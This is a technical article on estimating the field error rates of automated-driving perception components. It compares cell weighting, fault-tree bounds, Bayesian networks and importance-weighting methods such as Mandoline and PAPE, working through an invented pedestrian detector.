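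$$E = \frac{r + aW}{r + s + W} \qquad\qquad u = \frac{W}{r + s + W}$$

Here *a* is the success rate assumed before any data, and *W* is the weight of that assumption. With *a* at 0.5 and *W* at 2, the formula adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real counts. A second operation, called deduction, weights the result for each situation by how often that situation is expected to occur and combines the results into one figure.

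Herd and colleagues tested the camera detector YOLOv12 on the validation images of the driving dataset BDD100K. The table shows how often it detected people.

| Situation | People in the images | Expected detection rate | Uncertainty *u* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 375 | 58.1% | 0.0053 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 25.0% | 0.0833 |
| All images pooled | 24,650 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |

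The poor result in fog can't be seen in the pooled figure. The breakdown shows both the low rate and how little data supports it. Herd and colleagues would use this to justify more testing or a restriction on driving in fog.

The weighted overall detection rate was 65.32%, the same as the pooled rate. This is expected if the weights are each condition's share of the validation set, because weighting by those shares reproduces the pooled rate. The experiment therefore demonstrates the calculation but does not test whether the weights correct for a mismatch between the test data and the field.

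The weighted figure has about 21 times the variance of the pooled one, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 62.6% to 68.1% instead of 64.7% to 65.9%. Herd and colleagues consider the narrow interval overconfident because it ignores uncertainty about situations with little test data and about how often each situation occurs. However, if the images were a random sample from the field and the people in them were independent, the narrow interval would already account for chance variation in the mix of situations. A simulation with a known overall rate could show which width is right. The narrow interval is probably still too narrow, because people in the same image share its lighting and weather. Both calculations treat each person as a separate trial, so neither corrects for this.

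The imaginary failure in each situation matters more for components that rarely fail. For the invented detector, it raises the miss rate in night rain from 4.0% to 4.9% and the overall estimate from 0.62% to 0.71%. A cell without any test encounters would get a miss rate of 50%. If such a cell made up 1% of field encounters, it would add half a percentage point, almost doubling the estimate. A team can choose a lower starting rate but must justify the choice, which largely determines the result in a nearly empty cell. Changing the assumed success rate from 0.1 to 0.9 moved the expected detection rate from 21.7% to 28.3% in the 22 foggy examples, but had almost no effect in clear daylight.

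CUBICS can also learn from field data when the conditions are uncertain. If the estimated probability of rain is 80%, a miss adds 0.8 to the count for rain and 0.2 to the count for dry weather. This uses every observation but understates the differences between cells. Suppose the invented detector met equally many pedestrians on wet and dry nights, with true miss rates of 4% and 1%, and the weather estimate always gave the actual weather a probability of 80%. The measured miss rates would approach 3.4% and 1.6%.

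Herd and colleagues also simulated outright misclassification by moving results from clear days into other situations. The expected detection rate changed moderately for snowy nights, which had plenty of data, but even a little contamination visibly raised it for foggy dawns. By the formula above, moving 1% of the clear-day results (about 42 people) into foggy dawns would double the expected detection rate there to about 50%.

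### Conditions that overlap

A safety analysis often starts with a list of triggering conditions, several of which can hold at once. Suppose the team with the invented detector lists night, rain and dry days as separate entries.

| Entry | Share of field encounters | Field error rate | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 30% | 1.50% | 0.450% |
| Rain | 13% | 1.91% | 0.248% |
| Day, dry | 62% | 0.20% | 0.124% |
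| Sum | 105% | | 0.822% |

The result is 0.82% instead of 0.62%, because every miss in night rain counts twice, under "night" and under "rain". Shares that add up to more than 100% are a warning that conditions overlap, but the total can still look right if the list also leaves out other conditions.

The sum exceeds the true error rate by a factor equal to the average number of entries each miss belongs to. In the example, 32% of the misses happen in night rain and belong to two entries, while the rest belong to one. The average is 1.32, so the sum is 1.32 times the true rate of 0.62%, or 0.82%. If the list had ten conditions and four of them held during a typical miss, the sum would be about four times the true rate.

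Putze and colleagues accept this excess and use the sum as an upper bound. The Bonferroni inequality guarantees that the probability of at least one of several events is no greater than the sum of their probabilities. Their version follows a chain from a triggering condition *T* through a hazardous behaviour *B* and a hazardous event *E* to harm, and adds up all the chains that lead to the same harm:

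$$P(\text{harm}) \le \sum_{T,\,B,\,E} P(T)\; P(B \mid T)\; P(E \mid B, T)\; P(\text{harm} \mid E, B, T)$$

In their example, a truck ahead of the automated car has sheets of ice on its roof. In one chain of events, the car fails to see the ice properly, keeps its usual distance, and the ice falls on it. In another, the car starts to swerve around falling ice, stops swerving because of a vehicle in the next lane, and hits the ice. Both chains end in the same injury, so a calculation that covers only one hazardous behaviour, like the worked example in ISO 21448, omits part of the risk. An accident in which the car followed too closely and then abandoned a swerve would count in both chains, which makes the sum too high but never too low.

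The guarantee holds only if the list contains every chain that leads to the harm, as Putze and colleagues explicitly assume, and each probability is an average over all the circumstances in which its condition occurs. Suppose the team had measured the night error rate only on dry nights (1.0%) and the rain error rate only by day (0.6%), as it might on a test track where engineers change one factor at a time. The three products would then be 0.30%, 0.078% and 0.124%, which add up to 0.50%. Neither measurement includes the 4% error rate on rainy nights, so the sum is below the true 0.62% even though it counts rainy nights twice.

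If the upper bound is too loose, Putze and colleagues suggest inclusion-exclusion, which subtracts the overlaps. For a miss at night and a miss in rain,

$$P(\text{night miss or rain miss}) = P(\text{night miss}) + P(\text{rain miss}) - P(\text{miss in night rain})$$

This gives 0.450% + 0.248% − 0.200%, or 0.498%. Adding 0.124% for dry days restores the exact 0.62%. The correction requires the frequency and error rate of night rain, the same two figures the team would need to make night rain a cell.

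With more conditions, the formula adds the single terms, subtracts the pairs, adds the triples and so on. Ten conditions produce 1,023 terms, and Putze and colleagues acknowledge the extra validation effort. A team that knows only the error probabilities for the ten conditions and their 45 pairs can still state a range for the total, because the sum of the single terms is an upper bound and subtracting the pairs gives a lower bound.

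### Products along a fault tree

In *Identification and Quantification of Hazardous Scenarios for Automated Driving* (2020), Kramer, Neurohr and colleagues describe a method for systems with little or no field data. They developed it with German car makers and suppliers in the PEGASUS research project and applied it to a conceptual automated driving function for German highways.

Experts first apply keywords such as "too late" or "too small" to each manoeuvre and each part of the system, to find behaviour that could become hazardous. They then draw an environment fault tree for each hazard. An ordinary fault tree starts with an unwanted event and works down through its causes, with gates that show whether one cause is enough or several must occur together. Kramer and colleagues add gates for environmental conditions that let a fault spread, such as glare that makes a camera report the wrong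 thing.

The experts next remove everything from the tree except the environmental conditions and look for the minimal cut sets. A minimal cut set is a combination of conditions that is enough to cause the hazard but would not be if any one of them were absent. In one scenario from the project, the hazard arises from the combination of fog that impairs the lidar, poor light in a tunnel that impairs the cameras, and a slower car that cuts in from the left, outside the view of the front radar.

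Each condition *i* gets two numbers. The exposure *e* is the probability of meeting the condition per hour of driving, taken from representative data or, failing that, set to an upper limit from exposure catalogues or expert judgement. The error rate μ is the probability that the fault spreads through the tree when the condition is present. If nobody knows μ, the team sets it to 1. For a hazard *H* in a driving scenario *Z*, the team multiplies all exposures and error rates within a cut set *j*, adds up the cut sets, and multiplies by the probability of the scenario:

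$$P(H \cap Z) \le P(Z) \sum_j \prod_{i \in j} \mu_i\, e_i$$

If the bound is too high to be useful, the team repeats the calculation with more accurate estimates of the exposures and error rates. A useful bound then determines a probability class for the risk assessment.

Several features of the method raise the result. Adding the cut sets counts overlaps more than once, and setting an unknown μ to 1 assumes that the fault always spreads. Using exposure per hour can also inflate the product, since an hour that includes both fog and a tunnel may not include fog at the tunnel. But the product within a cut set can also be too low, in which case the formula does not give an upper bound.

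### Conditions that occur together

Multiplying the frequencies of two conditions gives the frequency of the combination only if the conditions are independent. If they occur together less often than independent conditions would, like snow and warm weather, the product is an upper bound. In the invented example, night makes up 30% of encounters and rain 13%, so the product is 3.9%, but night rain occurs in 5% of encounters because it rains more often at night than by day.

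CUBICS has the same weakness if a team calculates the frequency of each situation from separate figures for weather and time of day, because Herd and colleagues treat the two as independent and multiply them. For the invented detector, this would give 60.9% dry days, 9.1% rainy days, 26.1% dry nights and 3.9% rainy nights. The weighted sum would then be 0.59% instead of 0.62%.

This error is small because it is the product of two small numbers. Multiplying the frequencies understates the frequency of night rain by 1.1 percentage points. If darkness and rain each added a separate effect to the error rate for dry days, night rain would have an error rate of 1.4%, but the true rate is 2.6 points higher. The sum is therefore too low by 1.1% of 2.6 points, or 0.03 points. If the separate effects added up, multiplying the frequencies would cause no error in the sum. Multiplying is risky when conditions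 often coincide and together raise the error rate by much more than the sum of their separate effects.

Multiplying error rates can introduce far larger errors into the estimate. Suppose the car has a lidar as well as the invented camera detector, and the hazard occurs when both miss the same pedestrian in night rain. The camera misses 1.5% of pedestrians at night, averaged over wet and dry nights, and 4% in night rain. The lidar misses 2% of pedestrians in rain at any time of day, but it misses a quarter of those the camera misses, perhaps because both sensors have difficulty detecting dark, wet clothing.

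| Calculation | Hazards expected in 100,000 encounters |
|---|---|
| Both error rates unknown and set to 1: 30% × 13% | 3,900 |
| Rain and a lidar miss, ignoring the camera: 13% × 2% | 260 |
| True value: 5% × 4% × 25% | 50 |
| Sensors assumed independent within night rain: 5% × 4% × 2% | 4 |
| All four numbers multiplied: 30% × 1.5% × 13% × 2% | 1.2 |

With both error rates set to 1, the bound of Kramer and colleagues is safe but 78 times too high. A team that finds it too high and follows the advice to insert measured error rates gets 1.2, which is more than forty times too low, even though each of the four numbers is correct. The calculation becomes unsafe because measured error rates remove the overestimate that had compensated for ignoring the dependence.

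Kramer and colleagues know that events in a fault tree can depend on each other in unknown ways. They include a common cause analysis, which searches for single causes behind several events, such as a winter storm that brings both snow and poor visibility. But their formula has no term for the common causes this search finds. They expect that only comparisons with hazard rates in real traffic will show how well the method identifies hazards.

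A team without joint data can still calculate a bound that doesn't assume independence. The hazard requires both rain and a lidar miss, which occur together at a rate of 260 in 100,000, so it can't be more frequent than that. It also requires both night and a camera miss, which occur together at a rate of 450 in 100,000. The smaller rate is a valid upper bound, about five times the true value in this example. For a cut set with many conditions the bound is often much too high, but replacing a guess with an accurate measurement never makes it unsafe.

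The exact alternative makes every factor conditional on those before it, as Putze and colleagues do along each of their chains. Of all encounters, 30% are at night, and it rains in 16.7% of those. The camera misses 4% of pedestrians in night rain, and the lidar misses 25% of the pedestrians the camera missed. Multiplying these four factors gives the true rate of 50 in 100,000. The later factors are hard to measure. With 100 test encounters in night rain and four camera misses, the 25% would be based on a single pedestrian that both sensors missed.

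### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network can represent these dependencies without a separate table entry for every combination of conditions. As in the search for triggering conditions described earlier, arrows run from causes to effects. The probability of a complete set of circumstances is the product of each item's probability given its direct causes:

$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_i P(x_i \mid \text{causes of } x_i)$$

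With an arrow from time of day to rain, the network could use a 16.7% chance of rain at night and 11.4% by day, which would reproduce the 5% share of night rain.

*Systematic Modeling Approach for Environmental Perception Limitations in Automated Driving* (Adee, Gansch and Liggesmeyer, 2021) describes such a network for a detector that used four roof-mounted lidars. Two experts on these systems supplied the arrows. Weather affects the road surface and the illumination, both of which affect reflections, and reflections affect whether the detector misses an object. Occlusion and truncation (part of the object being outside the sensor's view) also affect misses. The researchers estimated the probabilities by counting how often each combination occurred in about 20,000 recorded examples, mostly from highways near Stuttgart.

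They divided the area around the car into 20-by-10-metre rectangles and gave each its own set of probabilities, because fog, for example, impairs detection more at long range. The resulting maps show more misses far from the car and among largely hidden objects.

Because frequencies and error rates are in separate tables, a team making a field estimate could replace the weather table with records from the city where the fleet will drive, without changing the error table. The team would still have to check that the intermediate tables apply there, since rain may produce different road surfaces and reflections in another city.

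For ten conditions with three levels each, a full table of frequencies contains 59,048 independent numbers, one fewer than the number of combinations because the shares add up to one. A network needs at most 180 if each condition depends directly on no more than two others. However, every missing arrow is an assumption of independence. A network without the arrow between night and rain would give night rain a share of 3.9% again. The network also reduces only the number of frequencies needed. If all ten conditions directly affect the detector, it still needs 59,049 error rates, unless intermediate causes such as reflection summarise several conditions.

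Adee and colleagues had too little data for some conditions. Their grid covers up to 140 metres ahead and behind and 50 metres to each side. It has 140 rectangles, with an average of about 140 examples each before any division by weather or occlusion. For fully visible objects, some rectangles had a miss rate of zero while their neighbours had much higher ones, and the experts asked for more data there. Rare states, such as the lighting in a tunnel, also had too few examples. Adee and colleagues note that artificially adding examples of such states would distort the overall probabilities, which is true if the team also counts frequencies from the enlarged data. If it takes the frequencies from the field, the extra examples can improve the error table without this distortion, provided they resemble real ones.

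They also tested how well the network could predict misses from one known condition at a time, and found accuracies between 72% and 76%. These accuracies are weak evidence that the probabilities are right, because if a detector misses a quarter of all objects, a program that always predicts "detected" is right 75% of the time. A better test for this purpose would compare predicted and observed miss rates in recordings from other drives, especially for the combinations of conditions that contribute most to the sum.

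For a short list of conditions, counting the combinations directly is simpler than using a Bayesian network. In the invented example, 100 of the 2,000 field encounters are in night rain, so the frequency of that combination is 5% and doesn't need to be calculated from other probabilities. A network becomes worthwhile when many combinations have too few examples to count and experts can justify the independence assumptions that its missing arrows represent.

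### Which mistakes raise the estimate

The table shows what several mistakes do to the invented detector's field error rate and whether they would work in the same direction elsewhere.

| Mistake | Result (correct: 0.62%) | Direction in general |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the night-rain error rate to 1 | 5.42% | Never too low |
| Adding night, rain and dry days | 0.82% | Never too low if the list is complete |
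| Adding an imaginary hit and miss to each cell | 0.71% | Too high if the detector misses less than half of the pedestrians in each cell |
| Multiplying the frequencies of night and rain | 0.59% | Too low if they tend to coincide and are worse together than their separate effects added up |
| Adding night, rain and dry days, with night and rain each measured alone | 0.50% | Too low if the error rate for both together exceeds the sum of the two rates |
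| Leaving out dry days because they contain no triggering condition | 0.50% | Never too high |

A team that wants a cautious estimate can tolerate mistakes that only raise it, though an estimate that is too high may still lead the team to restrict the wrong condition or spend its recording budget in the wrong place. A calculation with mistakes in both directions is more dangerous, because nobody can tell from the method whether the result is cautious.

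Mistakes can also cancel, so that the result looks right. Suppose the team adds up the contributions of night, rain and dry days, using error rates from the test set. The detector missed 13 of 1,000 pedestrians at night and 10 of 1,100 in rain, so the rates are 1.3% and 0.91%. The sum is 0.63%, almost exactly the correct figure. Counting night rain twice raises the sum by 0.20 percentage points, but using the test-set rates for night and rain lowers it by 0.19 points, because the test set contains too little night rain.

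The two estimates no longer agree if the fleet moves to a wetter city with 50% dry days, 10% rainy days, 20% dry nights and 20% rainy nights. The same shortcut then gives 0.89%, while adding up the four cells gives 1.16%.

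## Reweighting individual test examples

The weighted sum treats every encounter in a cell alike. Importance weighting gives each test example its own weight, the ratio of its probability in the field to its probability in the test data. Examples of situations that are common on the road but rare in the test set therefore count more. The weights can reflect properties for which the team has no cells, such as exactly how dark an image is. However, the team has to estimate these weights, which is difficult for camera images.

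### Why the weighted average is correct

Let *x* be an input, such as the camera images from one encounter. Let ℓ(*x*) be the loss, which is 1 if the detector misses the pedestrian and 0 otherwise. The importance weight is

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{field}}(x)}{p_{\text{test}}(x)}$$

Multiplying the loss by the weight and averaging over the test distribution gives

$$E_{\text{test}}[w(x)\,\ell(x)] = \sum_x p_{\text{test}}(x)\,\frac{p_{\text{field}}(x)}{p_{\text{test}}(x)}\,\ell(x) = \sum_x p_{\text{field}}(x)\,\ell(x) = E_{\text{field}}[\ell(x)]$$

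The test probabilities cancel and leave the field error rate. To estimate this rate, the team multiplies each test example's loss by the example's weight and averages the products. *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* (Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, 2010) shows that this estimate is unbiased if the weights are exact.

Weighting by cell is the special case in which *x* records only the cell. For the invented pedestrian detector, each test example's weight is its cell's field share divided by that cell's test share.

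| Cell | Test share | Field share | Weight | Misses | Weight × misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day, dry | 80% | 62% | 0.775 | 16 | 12.4 |
| Day, rain | 10% | 8% | 0.8 | 6 | 4.8 |
| Night, dry | 9% | 25% | 2.78 | 9 | 25.0 |
| Night, rain | 1% | 5% | 5 | 4 | 20.0 |
| All | 100% | 100% | | 35 | 62.2 |

The 35 misses count as 62.2, and dividing by 10,000 encounters gives the same 0.62% as the weighted sum.

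One of the calculation's two assumptions is that a given input is equally likely to cause an error in the test and in the field. Statisticians call this covariate shift, because only the distribution of the inputs, or covariates, changes. *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) credits the concept to Shimodaira, who used such weights to fit statistical models in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000).

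The other assumption is that the test data cover every input that occurs in the field. If the test set contained no night rain, the calculation would leave that condition out and return 0.42%. The average weight would then be 0.95 instead of 1, which the team could notice. If the team rescaled the weights to average 1, as many programs do, the estimate would be 0.44% and the warning would disappear. (Setting bounds on the error rate for inputs that the test data lack is a separate problem.)

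How finely the team describes an input determines which assumption is harder to satisfy. If *x* is the complete image, the assumption of equal error behaviour is easy to accept, because the detector responds to the same image in the same way wherever it was recorded. But no two recordings are identical, so the team can hardly check whether the test data cover all the images that occur in the field. If *x* is only the cell, the team can check coverage quickly. But the pedestrians in each cell must then be as hard to detect in the test data as in the field, and they would not be if the mix of lit and unlit streets differed.

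### The effective sample size of weighted data

Unequal weights make an estimate less precise, because fewer examples carry most of the weight. The usual measure of this loss is an effective sample size named after the survey statistician Leslie Kish:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

For the invented detector, the weights add up to 10,000 and their squares to 14,889, so the effective sample size is 6,716. This suggests that the weighted test set is as informative as 6,716 encounters drawn at random from the field, which would give a standard error of 0.10 percentage points.

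The true standard error is 0.13 points, as calculated earlier with the stratified formula. Kish's formula uses only the weights and assumes they are unrelated to the errors, but here the detector errs most often in the conditions with the largest weights. Only 13 of the 35 misses happened at night, but they account for 45 of the 62.2 weighted misses. A random field sample of about 3,470 encounters, roughly half the number Kish's formula gives, would have the same standard error.

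Applying the formula to the misses alone is more realistic. The weights of the 35 misses add up to 62.2 and their squares to 182.9, so the misses are equivalent to 21 equally weighted ones. Dividing 0.62% by the square root of 21, as for unweighted misses, gives a standard error of just under 0.14 points.

Kish's formula can rank two test sets in the wrong order. With 2,500 encounters in each cell, the effective sample size would be only 5,485, but the standard error would fall to the 0.08 points calculated earlier.

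### Estimating the weights with a classifier

A team with unlabelled field recordings can estimate the ratio without modelling either distribution. It pools the test and field recordings and trains a classifier to tell which set each example came from. If *h*(*x*) is the classifier's estimate of the probability that *x* came from the field, then

$$w(x) \approx \frac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{field}}} \cdot \frac{h(x)}{1 - h(x)}$$

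*Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula. The team with the invented detector has 10,000 test encounters and 2,000 field encounters, with 100 of each in night rain. A classifier whose only input is the cell would give a night-rain encounter a probability of 0.5 of coming from the field. The odds are then 1, and multiplying them by 10,000/2,000 gives the correct weight of 5. The probabilities have to be accurate, because an output of 0.6 would raise the weight to 7.5.

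With images, the classifier often separates test images from field images too well. Suppose a toll sticker on the windscreen is visible in every field image but in only 1% of test images. The sticker does not affect detection, but it strongly indicates which set an image came from. A good classifier would therefore give the 9,900 test encounters without a sticker weights close to zero, and the estimate would depend almost entirely on the other 100. At the test-set error rate, there is a 70% chance that these 100 contain no misses, and the estimated field error rate would then be about zero.

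Chen, Goel and colleagues (2022) demonstrated the problem on artificial data in *MANDOLINE*. They added an irrelevant feature that was present in all field examples and in a small share of the test examples. When that share was small enough, the estimate based on the classifier's weights was off by more than the original difference between test and field performance. Weighting only by the relevant feature gave a relative error of 0.01.

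Many small differences between test and field images can reduce the effective sample size as much as one obvious clue. If a feature is present in half of the test images and two thirds of the field images, weighting by it reduces the effective sample size from 10,000 to 9,000. Weighting by ten such features, all independent of each other, leaves about 3,500, and weighting by fifty leaves about 50. An image contains far more than fifty features, and the loss is just as large even if none of them affects the detector.

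Other methods include kernel mean matching, which chooses weights that make the average features of the test data match those of the field data, and least-squares importance fitting, which fits the ratio directly. Both still need a description of the image that contains the relevant information and little else. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) addresses ratios that have no upper limit, but large weights make the error-rate estimate depend on a few examples even when the weights are accurate.

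### What clipping and normalising trade away

Even exact weights can be unusable. In one of Cortes and colleagues' examples, a single quantity is normally distributed with the same mean in the test data and the field, but its standard deviation is ten times as large in the field. A few extreme test examples get such large weights that they outweigh all the others. For normal distributions, the weights have finite variance only if the standard deviation in the test data is more than about 71% of that in the field. A test set that varies less than the field is therefore a poor basis for reweighting, even if its average conditions match those in the field.

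A common remedy is clipping, which replaces every weight above a chosen limit with the limit. This reduces the variance but biases the estimate. If the team with the invented detector clipped its weights at 2, the estimate would fall from 0.62% to 0.43% and the standard error from about 0.13 to 0.08 percentage points. The 95% interval would then be 0.27% to 0.59%, which excludes the correct value. Unless the team rescales the weights afterwards, clipping lowers the estimate whenever it affects an example on which the component errs, making the component look safer.

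Cortes and colleagues tested clipping on an artificial learning task. It made no difference until they clipped the largest 1% of the weights, and then the trained classifier got worse. They expect clipping to be less useful when large weights reflect a real difference between the datasets than when they come from a poor estimate of the ratio. They had more success sorting the examples by weight, dividing them into groups and giving each example its group's average weight, which amounts to forming cells from the weights themselves.

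Self-normalisation divides the sum of the weighted losses by the sum of the weights instead of the number of examples. This cancels any constant factor by which all the weights are wrong, but the estimate is no longer exactly unbiased. No example can have more than 100% of the total weight, though a single example can still have nearly all of it and dominate the estimate. Cortes and colleagues prove that the normalised and original weights are close with high probability if the weights have a finite second moment (the average of their squares).

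A team can also correct only part of the difference. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (Zhang, Xie and Zhang, 2026) combines prediction models fitted with different degrees of weighting, in proportions determined from the data. Some bias may be acceptable if it makes predictions more stable, but in a safety estimate the direction of the bias matters more. Averaging the weighted and unweighted results for the invented detector would give 0.49%, which is optimistic compared with 0.62%.

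### When the mix of right answers changes

Importance weighting can also correct for label shift, in which the classes occur with different frequencies in the field than in the test data but the examples within each class look the same. Each example's weight is its class's share in the field divided by that class's share in the test data. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) treats label shift and covariate shift as the two common cases that weighting can correct.

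The field shares are unknown without labels, but the component's own answers can reveal them. Suppose that a classifier decides whether an object is a pedestrian. In a test set with equally many pedestrians and other objects, it recognises 95% of the pedestrians and mistakes 2% of the other objects for pedestrians. In the field, it reports pedestrians for 20.6% of objects. If π is the true share of pedestrians, then

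$$0.206 = 0.95\,\pi + 0.02\,(1 - \pi)$$

so π is 20%. The error rate is 3.5% on the test set and 2.6% in the field, where the easier class is more common. Lipton, Wang and Smola published this kind of correction in 2018. It would go wrong for a camera that meets more pedestrians at night, since a pedestrian in the dark does not look like one at noon. In the running example, every encounter involves a pedestrian, so there is only one class and nothing to correct.

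Later methods build on the same equations. In *LEAP*, Volpi et al. (2025) solve a system of linear equations for how often each true class receives each answer, and find that this tends to beat existing methods under label shift. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) allows the labels and a few input features to change together. This is closer to what happens on the road, but the estimate then depends on the assumption that only a few features have changed.

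### Mandoline and named conditions

Mandoline, by Chen, Goel and colleagues, computes importance weights using only conditions that users define. It borrows from polling and epidemiology, where analysts adjust a sample for known differences from the population. Users write slicing functions, each of which checks whether an example meets one condition, such as an image showing a night scene. A function can use a metadata tag or a rough rule, and it can abstain.

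Chen, Goel and colleagues sort the properties of an example into four groups:

- known properties that affect performance and change in frequency, such as night and rain in the running example
- hidden properties that also affect performance and change in frequency, but for which nobody has written a function
- properties that change in frequency but don't affect performance, such as the toll sticker
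- properties that don't change in frequency

Weighting by the known and hidden properties together would give the correct answer. Mandoline weights only by the known properties, so a hidden property can distort the estimate, although the sticker can't.

Mandoline does not need a separate weight for every combination of slices. It assumes that the weight has the form

$$w(g) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \delta_i\, g_i + \sum_{(i,j)} \delta_{ij}\, g_i\, g_j\Big)$$

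where *g* is 1 or −1 for each slice, and the second sum includes only pairs that the user has declared to be related. Each slice can belong to at most one pair. The program fits the numbers δ so that the weighted test data match the field data in the frequency of every slice and every declared pair. It uses half of the test data to fit the weights and the other half to estimate the performance. Ten slices in five pairs require 15 numbers, while a table of all their combinations would require 1,023.

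For the invented detector, declaring night and rain as a pair reproduces the four cell weights and the estimate of 0.62%. Without the pair, Mandoline would still match the 30% of encounters at night and the 13% in rain, but it would put encounters in rain at night at 3.6% instead of 5%. The estimate would then be 0.59%, the same as from multiplying the separate frequencies.

Slicing functions make mistakes, so users can supply a correction matrix for each slice, which gives the probability that the condition holds given the function's answer. On artificial data, this correction made estimates more accurate. But each matrix covers only one slice, so it can't account for mistakes that depend on another slice. In the earlier example of wet streets mistaken for rain, 96% of all test encounters tagged as rain took place in rain, but only 69% of those at night did. The team could avoid this problem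 by making night rain its own slice.

### The terms of the error bound

Chen, Goel and colleagues prove an upper bound on Mandoline's error that holds with probability 1 − ε. In simplified notation,

$$|L_{\text{field}} - \hat{L}| \le B_{\text{hidden}} + B_{\text{tags}} + \hat{M}\,(c + 1)\sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\varepsilon)}{n}}$$

*B*<sub>hidden</sub> measures how much the mix of hidden properties within the slices differs between the test data and the field. *B*<sub>tags</sub> comes from errors in the correction matrices and grows with the largest weight. More test data reduces neither term. The last term is the sampling error, where *M̂* is the largest estimated weight, *n* is the number of labelled test examples, and *c* is a constant that depends on the test data.

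The bound is useful for locating errors, but it is too loose to show that an error rate is low. With 10,000 test encounters, a largest weight of 5 and 95% confidence, the last term alone exceeds 10 percentage points, even when *c* is zero. The hidden mix of lit and unlit streets would add 15 points to the bound, although it changed the estimate in the earlier example by only about 0.2 points. It would add this much because the bound covers the worst case, in which the component is always right on lit streets and always wrong on unlit ones.

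### How accurate the estimates were

Chen, Goel and colleagues tested Mandoline on image and text classifiers, using target data for which they knew the correct answers. The table shows the average error in the estimated accuracy, in percentage points.

| Task and change in the data | No weighting | Classifier weights | Mandoline |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA: more blurry images (ResNet-50) | 1.74 | 0.53 | 0.16 |
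| CivilComments: different mix of identity groups | 1.62 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| SNLI to MNLI: more varied sentence pairs | 6.2 | 5.5 | 3.6 |

In the CelebA test, a network classified faces as male or female. Blurry images made up 1% of the source data and 30% of the target data. The network was right on 97.5% of the sharp images and 91% of the blurry ones. Because "blurry" was the only slice, Mandoline made the same calculation as a weighted sum with two cells. Two other weighting methods that used image features, kernel mean matching and a version of least-squares fitting, were no better than leaving the data unweighted.

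In the CivilComments test, a language model identified toxic comments. Classifier weights gave the most accurate estimates, so named slices are not always the best choice. Using simple keyword searches instead of annotations to define the identity groups reduced the error slightly, from 0.12 to 0.10 points.

The last row covers eight language models that judged whether one sentence follows from another. Chen, Goel and colleagues had no list of the relevant differences between the two datasets, so they sorted the examples by the model's answer and how uncertain it was. Mandoline's largest error for any model was 5.9 points, compared with 17.9 for classifier weights and 15.6 without weighting. When they merged two of the three answers, classifier weights had a larger average error (3.7 points) than no weighting (3.0), and Mandoline's average error was 1.6.

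A harder test used HANS, a dataset of sentence pairs that share many words. In the original SNLI data, only 1.7% of such pairs had the answer "does not follow", compared with half in HANS. Using only a slice for shared words left an error of 16.9 points, because reweighting by that slice could not correct the difference in answers within it. Adding slices in turn for signs of contradiction, sentence structure and the model's uncertainty reduced the error to 11.8, 6.9 and then 5.9 points.

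Chen, Goel and colleagues then added the output of a classifier that separated the two datasets, and the error fell to 0.6 points, compared with 1.2 points for the classifier weights alone. However, they had moved 1% of the HANS examples, with labels, into the source data, and the classifier identified these examples perfectly. A safety team would be doing the equivalent if it labelled a small sample of field data and gave it most of the weight. The 0.6-point result therefore does not show what slices can achieve without labelled field examples.

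These estimation errors are large compared with the error rates in safety work. The 0.16 points for CelebA would be a quarter of the invented detector's field error rate, and more than half of the 0.27-point correction the weighting is supposed to make. The 3.6 points for sentence pairs would be nearly six times the detector's rate. The comparison is not quite fair, because the tested models were wrong much more often than the detector, and estimation errors tend to shrink when the underlying rates are low. The network in the CelebA test was wrong on 4.4% of the target images, so 0.16 points is about 4% of its error rate. But none of these tests shows that the same relative accuracy is achievable for a component that fails in less than 1% of cases.

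### Methods that use the component's confidence

Białek and colleagues combine importance weights with the component's own confidence scores in a method called PAPE. They first estimate the weights with a classifier. They then use the weighted test data to learn how often an answer with a given score is right, convert each score in the field into that probability, and average the probabilities. This gives smoother estimates than weighting individual errors, because each answer contributes a probability instead of a zero or a one.

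Białek and colleagues, three of whom worked at the monitoring software company NannyML, tested PAPE on US census data, using 959 combinations of dataset and model, with field batches of 2,000 examples. They expressed errors in standard errors, where one standard error is the typical chance variation in a batch. For accuracy, the average error was 1.62 if they assumed that nothing had changed, 1.04 with importance weighting, and 0.97 with PAPE. Chance alone would give about 0.82. They left out Mandoline because it needs information from the user. They caution that PAPE works best with few input features, and fails if the relationship between inputs and right answers changes or if field inputs lie outside the range of the test data.

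Weighting thus helped on low-dimensional tables, but its improvement over simpler methods varies. Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, found that averaging a model's confidence often beat more complex methods, and that the best method depended heavily on the case. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, avoid density ratios by measuring how closely the model agrees with a reference that combines the model's own predictions with those of a large general-purpose model.

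Neither approach handles missed pedestrians well. A detector scores each pedestrian it reports but not those it misses, so averaging its scores can estimate the share of false alarms but not the miss rate. Comparing the detector with the reference model leaves out any pedestrian both miss, such as someone in dark clothing.

### When the recording changes instead of the road

A fault in the system that records field data can also change the data. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, show that importance weighting can then do harm. They used a model that predicts which customers will cancel a music subscription, and simulated a change in customers' behaviour and a database fault that set the recorded activity of half the customers to zero. The table shows the error in the estimated F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that reflects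 both misses and false alarms.

| What changed | No weighting | Importance weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Customers became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Activity records were lost | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 |

Lost records make active customers look inactive, so importance weighting gives more weight to test customers who really were inactive and likely to cancel. The assumption that customers with the same inputs have the same outcomes no longer holds, even though the customers have not changed.

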